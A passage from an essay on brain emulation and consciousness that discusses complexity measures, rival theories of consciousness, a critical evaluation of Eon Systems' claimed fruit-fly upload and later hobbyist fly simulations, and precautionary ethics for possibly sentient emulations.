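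The chip test could still expose missing functions, such as the peptide release that a spikes-only chip leaves out, but nobody has carried it out. Existing prostheses either replace parts of the senses or work alongside brain tissue. Cochlear implants replace lost cells in the inner ear by stimulating the hearing nerve, but the brain receiving the signals is intact. Electrodes in the visual cortex can make blind volunteers see spots of light, but the surrounding cortex still processes the signals. In 2018, Hampson and colleagues came somewhat closer to the chip test. Their model predicted the firing of neurons in one part of the hippocampus from the firing in another, and they used its predictions to stimulate patients' own neurons as the patients tried to remember images. Memory improved by about 35 percent, which suggests that spike patterns carry much of what the hippocampus contributes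 to memory. The study doesn't show whether a chip could replace the hippocampus, since all the original cells remained. Experience also may not depend on the hippocampus.

### Measures of complexity

Doctors need to know whether patients who can't respond are conscious, and one of their best tools doesn't depend on behaviour. The perturbational complexity index, which Casali and colleagues introduced in 2013, measures how the cortex reacts to a jolt. A magnetic pulse stimulates the brain through the skull, and electrodes on the scalp record the echo. A computer turns the recording into a grid of ones and zeros that shows which places were significantly active at which moments, then measures how hard the grid is to compress:

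PCI = c log₂(L) / (L H)

Here L is the number of entries in the grid and c is the number of distinct patterns the compression program finds. H is the uncertainty of a single entry, in bits, given the fraction of ones. Dividing by H corrects for some grids being more active than others.

In a grid of 1,024 entries, half of them ones, log₂(L) is 10 and H is 1. If the program finds 40 distinct patterns, the index is about 0.39, and if it finds 20, the index is about 0.20. A high score requires a response that is both widespread and varied, so a low score can mean either that the response stayed in one place or that it spread everywhere in the same form.

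In 2016, Casarotto and colleagues tested the index on 150 people whose state they could establish from reports given at the time or after waking. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious without error. When they tested 43 patients diagnosed as in a vegetative state, 9 scored above the cut-off. In an earlier study of 18 volunteers, Sarasso and colleagues found that the index was low under propofol and xenon but stayed high under ketamine. The volunteers on ketamine were unresponsive but reported dreams when they woke. So the index tracks reported experience better than responsiveness does. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes similar results in rats, whose cortex gave simpler and less coordinated responses to direct stimulation under propofol or sevoflurane.

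Modellers can apply the same test to a simulated brain. In 2025, Sacha and colleagues built a whole-brain model from equations for the average activity of groups of neurons, including the conductances of the main synaptic receptors. Changing the settings for GABA-A or NMDA receptors to mimic the effects of anaesthetics switched the model into slow waves and made it respond less to stimulation. Luppi and colleagues combined maps of brain connections with gene expression data in models of the human, macaque and mouse brain. Varying local inhibition according to the activity of the gene PVALB, which marks a type of inhibitory neuron, was especially effective at changing integrated information. In the macaque model, stimulating the central thalamus restored integration, as it had in living macaques.

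These models belong near level 3, yet they reproduce the network effects of a molecular change. This is evidence that a coarse model can summarise that change with a few parameters, at least for the difference between being awake and being anaesthetised. It doesn't follow that level 3 is enough for consciousness. The complexity index was validated in human brains, where a high score occurs together with living neurons, electric fields, metabolism and everything else that the theories disagree about. Whether a high score also indicates consciousness in a simulated cortex depends on which of these features consciousness requires, and that is still unresolved. On IIT, the simulation's score would not matter, because the relevant structure is in the computer's circuits, and an experimenter would have to disturb the chips to learn about it.

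A low score would be more informative. If an emulation at some level couldn't produce complex responses under any reasonable settings, it would lack something found in every conscious person tested so far. Its makers would then have good reason to try a finer level, whatever theory of consciousness they hold.

### Adversarial collaborations

Different theories of consciousness imply that different levels matter, so evidence for one theory would be indirect evidence for its level. In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment and on which results would count against each side. The most prominent one, published by the Cogitate Consortium in 2025, tested IIT against global neuronal workspace theory, a version of workspace theory that ties the broadcast to a network including the prefrontal cortex.

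The consortium showed 256 people images such as faces, objects and letters for varying lengths of time and measured their brain activity with three methods, including electrodes inside the skulls of epilepsy patients. IIT predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay active and synchronised for as long as an image was visible. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when the image appeared and another when it disappeared.

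The results contradicted predictions of both theories. Activity in some areas at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image, but those areas did not show the sustained synchrony that IIT predicted. The prefrontal cortex carried information about some features of the images but not others, and mostly lacked the second burst. Hoel counts the project among failed collaborations, which seems too harsh. It didn't eliminate either theory, but it refuted specific predictions that both sides had agreed to.

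The results provide almost no evidence about levels of emulation, because they concern where activity occurs and how long it lasts, and a model of cell populations could in principle reproduce either pattern. Supporters of a theory can also revise the link between its core claims and the brain area or timing they predicted, and a failed prediction about timing does not affect the theory's claim about grain.

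IIT makes one prediction that would bear on grain. It holds that neurons that happen to be silent still contribute to an experience, because they could have fired. If an experimenter used a drug or light to make those same neurons unable to fire, the experience should change, even though the activity would be exactly as before. This is the purest form of the first comparison in the screening-off design, because only the neurons' ability to fire changes. It also has the same limit as that design. The person can't report a difference unless spikes change somewhere, and other theories can then explain the report by that change.

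### Agnosticism, and the view that nothing is left to find

The philosopher Tom McClelland thinks we should accept that we don't know, and may not be able to find out. His argument concerns artificial consciousness in general. He argues that claims about consciousness should rest on scientific evidence, but that this evidence comes from living organisms and doesn't show which of their features are necessary for consciousness. Both the claim that the right organisation is enough and the claim that biology is essential therefore go beyond the evidence. An emulation is a particularly hard case on his view, because it shares as much organisation with a human being as any machine could, but none of the biology.

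McClelland's position fits the evidence above fairly well. Anaesthetics, cooling and brain stimulation change what a brain does but leave it a living brain, so no combination of them separates its organisation from its material. Experiments can still show that a level is too coarse, and if the missing detail affects behaviour, that conclusion would hold under both biological and functionalist theories.

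Chandaria and colleagues recommend a less complete agnosticism, in which people state how confident they are that each level is the one that matters and revise this as evidence arrives. They assume that the rule linking organisation to experience can be discovered. This excludes several views, including epiphenomenalism, on which experiences have no effects, and mysterianism, on which the rule exists but humans can't grasp it. They argue that this kind of research would be hopeless if these views were true, but don't claim that the views are false. McClelland could share their assumption and still doubt that enough evidence will ever arrive.

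A committed functionalist thinks that both kinds of agnostic are waiting for a fact that doesn't exist. Once we know what a copy can notice, remember, prefer and describe, and how its internal states bring this about, we know everything about its mind. In a passage that Hoel quotes, the philosopher Daniel Dennett says that making information available throughout the brain doesn't cause consciousness; "rather, it is consciousness". On this view, the value of 0.5 in the calculation above comes from confusion rather than ignorance, since a faithful copy without experience isn't possible.

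Kleiner and Hoel would class a theory like this as unfalsifiable, because its predictions follow from whatever the system can report. Functionalists can reply that the theory claims an identity, as when we say that temperature in a gas is the motion of its molecules, and nobody looks for gases in which the two differ. But physicists accepted that identity after measuring temperature and molecular motion separately. Here there is only one set of measurements, so functionalists have to argue that there was never anything else to measure. People who are more certain of their own experience than of any theory are unlikely to agree.

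Even if functionalism is right, the question of which level matters remains. Dennett's formula is about information being available, and two copies can make the same information available through processes that differ in their finer steps. Functionalists disagree about which of those steps belong to the mind and which only implement it, and a copy's reports can't settle that disagreement either.

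## How to judge a claimed emulation

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Six months later, hobbyists were posting videos of "fly brains" playing computer games. A reader who meets a claim of this kind can check it by asking seven questions in order:

1. Which level of emulation does the claim concern, and for which parts of the animal?
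2. Which of the model's parameters did the builders measure, which did they fit, and which did they guess?
3. Has anyone tested its predictions on new stimuli, and on disturbances such as silencing a cell?
4. Would the model do as well with its connections shuffled?
5. How much of the behaviour comes from a trained controller?
6. Which success criterion does the model meet?
7. What follows about consciousness?

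The order matters because a poor answer limits what the later answers can show. For example, if a controller produces the behaviour regardless of what the brain model does, the behaviour is not evidence that the brain model meets a criterion or has experiences.

### What Eon claimed

Eon's video shows a virtual fly following invisible taste cues towards slices of banana. Virtual dust builds up on its body, so it stops to groom, then walks on and eats. Futurism quotes Eon cofounder Alex Wissner-Gross, who described it as "a copy of a biological brain" and denied that it was an animation or "a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology".

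The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, went further a couple of days after the video came out. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), he called the model "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy", but acknowledged that nobody had scanned the fly's body and that the model cannot form long-term memories.

The technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), followed on 10 March and is much more cautious. The team describes its work as an integration of published models and says the results do not prove that structure alone can recover all of a fly's behaviour. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* later reported that Philip Shiu, who built the brain model and now works at Eon, said the fly is "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

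### The level and the parameters

Eon's brain model is the network of identical point neurons that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, so it belongs at level 4. Eon added the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues and feeds its predicted activity into the matching neurons of Shiu's network. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints, which runs in a physics simulator.

In a living fly, the ventral nerve cord lies between the brain and the legs. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that the cord has about 15,000 neurons and that Eon simulates none of them. The claim to level 4 therefore covers only the brain.

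Even for the brain, it is unclear whether the model would count as a minimal brain emulation under the 2025 definition. The full connectome has 139,255 neurons. Shiu's model had more than 125,000, about 90 percent of that, which is borderline. Eon gives approximately 140,000, which is enough.

| Part of the model | Source of its values |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and by how many synapses | Measured with electron microscopy |
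| Whether each neuron excites or inhibits | Inferred from images of its synapses |
| Strength of a single synapse | One constant for the whole brain, fitted by trial and error |
| Threshold, time constant and delay | One assumed value of each for all neurons |
| Effect of sugar or dust on the senses | Neurons known from experiments, activation chosen by hand |
| Effect of the brain on speed and turning | Neurons known from experiments, size of the effect chosen by hand |
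| Movement of the legs | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Shape of the body | Measured with an X-ray scan |

The values chosen by hand matter because they can hide errors in the brain model. Suppose that the body turns at a speed of

k (r_right − r_left)

where r_right and r_left are the firing rates of the steering neurons on each side. If the real rates differ by 20 spikes a second and the model's differ by only 10, a value of k twice as large produces the right turn anyway. A builder who adjusts k until the fly reaches the banana can't then cite its arrival as evidence that the neurons fire correctly. Eon's team says openly that such mappings are "somewhat arbitrarily chosen by hand" and that measuring how each neuron's firing rate relates to movement might be a solution.

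### Predictions and the 91 percent

Andregg does not say what the 91 percent measures, and the technical account contains no accuracy figure for the embodied fly. The number probably comes from Shiu's 2024 study, where about nine in ten of the testable predictions were right. If so, it applies to a brain model without a body and doesn't measure how closely the virtual fly's movements match a real fly's.

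Eon's account reports no comparison between the embodied fly and living flies under new conditions, though some useful tests would be easy to design. One would compare how they respond to sugar after eating. A living fly's response depends on whether it is hungry, but Eon's team says internal states are largely missing from the model, so the embodied fly would presumably keep eating however much it had eaten. Another test would silence the same steering neuron in living flies and in the model, then compare how they turn.

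Critics also want tests of the activity inside the brain. Preserving Hope asks whether the model shows the "bump" of activity that acts as a real fly's compass, moving around a ring of neurons as the fly turns. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that an emulation scores higher when its neurons fire in the same patterns as the animal's, even if it reaches the food no faster. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation, also wants to compare the emulation with the animal when the fly isn't performing a task. This would be a demanding test for Eon's model, whose neurons are silent unless something stimulates them.

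Andregg says the demonstration's success shows how much information lies in the wiring "rather than the neuron model", which he considers good news for emulation. But Eon used only one neuron model. To show that the neuron model matters little, the company would have to run the same wiring with more detailed neurons and find that the results hardly changed.

### Shuffled wiring and the worm's brain

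Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus who co-wrote the visual model, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. About two weeks after Eon's announcement, *The digital sphinx* (2026), by Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington, supported this point with an experiment that connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a fly's body. The team kept the worm network fixed and used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, to train artificial networks that linked it to the body. The fly learned to walk.

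Brunton's team says that a randomly connected network would have done equally well, since all the learning took place in the trained part. They didn't test this, and reviewers for the journal eLife asked them to, either by shuffling the worm's connections or by replacing the worm with a random network. One reviewer noted that worms crawl rhythmically, so the worm's wiring may have contributed a rhythm useful for walking.

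The sphinx also differs from Eon's fly. According to The Transmitter, Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the fly's parts, but the company's own account describes links set by hand and walking controllers trained by imitation. Outsiders can't check, because Eon published no code or paper with its claim. If Eon's account is right, shuffling the brain's connections might well disrupt the fly's behavior. The fly eats only if activity from its taste neurons reaches a particular motor neuron, MN9, and in a shuffled brain it might never get there.

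A shuffled control could show that the wiring matters for choosing when to eat. Preserving Hope suggests a different control, replacing the brain with a script that grooms if there is dust, feeds if there is sugar, and otherwise walks forward. The video would look much the same. If the shuffled brain fails and the script succeeds, the wiring carries information, but the task is too easy to show that a brain is needed.

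### What the body does by itself

In Eon's system, trained controllers move the legs, not the brain model. The model has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body, but Eon reads only a handful of them. One sets forward speed, two control steering, and others trigger grooming. Every 15 milliseconds, Eon's software converts their activity into commands, which the controllers turn into joint movements.

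Eon's team compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. The analogy is reasonable for predicting where the fly goes, but the video looks alive mostly because of how the fly moves its legs, which corresponds to the engine. Wissner-Gross denies that the fly is a reinforcement learning policy. That may be literally true of the walking controllers, since they learned by imitation, but they did learn to mimic biology.

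Carboncopies warns that such a body can also correct the brain's mistakes, since its stabilisers can turn a badly timed signal into a normal step. Sending the body random commands and seeing how much of the behaviour remains is a direct way to measure this.

The neural activity displayed beside the fly can also mislead. According to Carboncopies, the flashing neurons come from the visual model, while Shiu's model triggers the behaviour. Eon's team describes the visual activity as "decorative" for now because it has little influence on what the fly does.

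Training the connectome itself raises the same problem. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a network with the fly's wiring to control a simulated body in several kinds of movement. This shows that such a network can learn to move a simulated fly body. To find out whether real flies control their movements in the same way, researchers would have to compare the network's activity with activity in real fly brains.

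### The criterion Eon's fly meets

Eon's fly does not meet criterion 3 in Sandberg and Bostrom's table, which requires a substantial range of basic brain activity. It cannot meet criterion 4 without learning. Criterion 5 would also require evidence that the model behaves like the particular fly whose brain was scanned, and nobody has offered any.

The model is a reasonable candidate for a partial emulation of the feeding and grooming circuits at level 4, attached to a simulation of everything from the nerve cord down. Asimov Press also requires plasticity for a viable emulation, and says that no existing model meets all of its requirements.

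Andregg has replied that there are different levels of upload. Preserving Hope answers that, by that standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, before Eon did anything, and so is any model that uses a connectome. That seems right. Emulation does come in degrees, but calling something an uploaded animal implies that a particular animal has been copied, which is criterion 5. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon and runs the Brain Preservation Foundation, had privately told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

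### The flies of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 Janelia, Google Research and their partners released MaleCNS, a connectome of an adult male fly with about 166,000 neurons and 125 million synapses. It includes the nerve cord that Eon's model lacked. Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026) describes simulated flies that park cars, dance to "YMCA" and slice kebabs. One of their makers, Mark Unthank, said the usual aim was to find "the dumbest thing we can make it do".

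The Beat Saber fly appears to hit targets in time to music. According to Mineault, its author explained that the model was overtrained on one track and does not work on others because it makes little use of visual input. Since the model fails on new stimuli, its performance on the original track is weak evidence about the connectome.

Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, connected the whole network to a flying insect in Minecraft. Playground.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* says that neural activity, not scripts, guides the fly's flight, but Huxiu's *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026) describes such demonstrations as the connectome plus human-designed rules. Both could be true if the activity selects among actions that a programmer wrote. Shuffling the connections would show whether the selection depends on the fly's wiring.

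Alex Wormuth's Doom fly is more openly documented. His program turns each frame of the game into 3,335 brightness signals and 811 colour signals for the model's light-sensing cells. When the player takes damage, it stimulates two dopamine neurons, which changes the strength of nearly 4,200 connections in the region where flies store learned associations. Business Standard instead describes a dopamine signal for killing enemies. Wormuth warns that he has no proof that the fly learns to survive longer and that an earlier version failed tests of conditioning. He published his code, so other people can repeat the tests.

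Such projects would validate the practical usefulness of the fruit fly brain map only if the map did better than a random network of the same size, and a successful game can't show that by itself. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, thinks the projects do validate it. Nelson Spruston, Janelia's director, welcomed the projects but said everyone already knows that a fly's brain generates movement, and Janelia's goal was to find out how.

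### "Virtual fly brains are not conscious"

Before his analysis, Mineault says flatly that nobody has uploaded a fly and that "virtual fly brains are not conscious". His technical analysis supports the claim about uploading very well, but the claim about consciousness needs a separate argument.

Several things count in his favour. The behaviour in the videos comes largely from training, so it gives no reason to suspect experience. The basic model has no hormones, no changing internal states and no activity of its own between stimuli. Most theories connect experience with ongoing activity, and several, including integrated information theory, would almost certainly rule out experience in an ordinary computer in any case.

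Someone who believes that a coarse level is sufficient could reply that this shows only a lack of evidence for consciousness. If consciousness depends on feedback, the model has plenty, because it includes the feedback loops in the fly's connectome. The missing chemistry would then be irrelevant. It also wouldn't matter that a controller moves the legs, since a dreaming person has experiences without controlling their body.

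This reply is fair, but it only weakly supports the defender's case. A level is sufficient only if a model gets the dynamics at that level right, and correct wiring does not guarantee this. The fly model gives every neuron the same threshold and lacks the background activity that would keep a loop running. The defender would also have to assume that real flies are conscious.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50 percent chance that flies are conscious, a 30 percent chance that an accurate level 4 copy on an ordinary computer would share that consciousness, and a 5 percent chance that the present model is accurate enough. Multiplying these gives an overall probability of about 0.8 percent. If a later model had an 80 percent chance of being accurate enough, the overall probability would be 12 percent. Mineault's conclusion is reasonable as a practical judgement about the present flies,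 but it will become harder to defend as the models improve.

In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, Webb (2026) writes that the fly model is unlikely to be sentient, by which he means able to feel. The demonstrations still give him "a nagging feeling of wrongness", but he doesn't want them to stop.

### Acting before anyone knows

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, proposed a rule for such cases in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014). Under his principle of assuming the most, people should assume that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original, and treat it accordingly. A virtual mouse would then get the same protections as a laboratory mouse. Sandberg argues that it is better to protect an emulation that has no mental life than to mistreat one that can suffer. Some protections would also be easier to provide in software, since researchers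 could block activity related to pain without the side effects of a drug.

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of feeling that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions against them. He argues that precautions should be proportionate to the risk, and wants panels of ordinary citizens to help decide what is proportionate. Birch counts adult insects as candidates. Counting an emulated fly as one would also require evidence that it reproduces whatever makes the original a candidate, which the answers to the earlier questions could provide. Eon's fly does not seem to meet this standard at present.

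One objection to precautions is that they would burden harmless research. Neuroscientists run simulations thousands of times, stop them halfway and delete them. An ethics review for each run would slow work that might cure diseases and reduce experiments on living animals. The same rule would also apply to hobby projects, such as a teenager's simulated fly that plays Doom.

Sandberg's principle would add very little burden for flies. British and European law on animal experiments protects vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, but not insects, so a virtual fly treated like a laboratory fly would need no review. The objection has more force for mice, Eon's next target, because they are protected and strict rules could remove one reason for replacing live mice with virtual ones. Blocking the emulation's pain activity would often be a good compromise, though not in research on pain itself.

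Builders can also take some precautions with almost no effort. Andregg promises to give his fly "a rich environment, not just a test box", which at least follows from his claim to have uploaded an animal. But a model that can't learn and has only a few senses would gain little from one. Not stimulating the neurons that signal harm would make more sense. Wormuth's program, for instance, could change the 4,200 connections directly after each hit, without making the punishment neurons fire.
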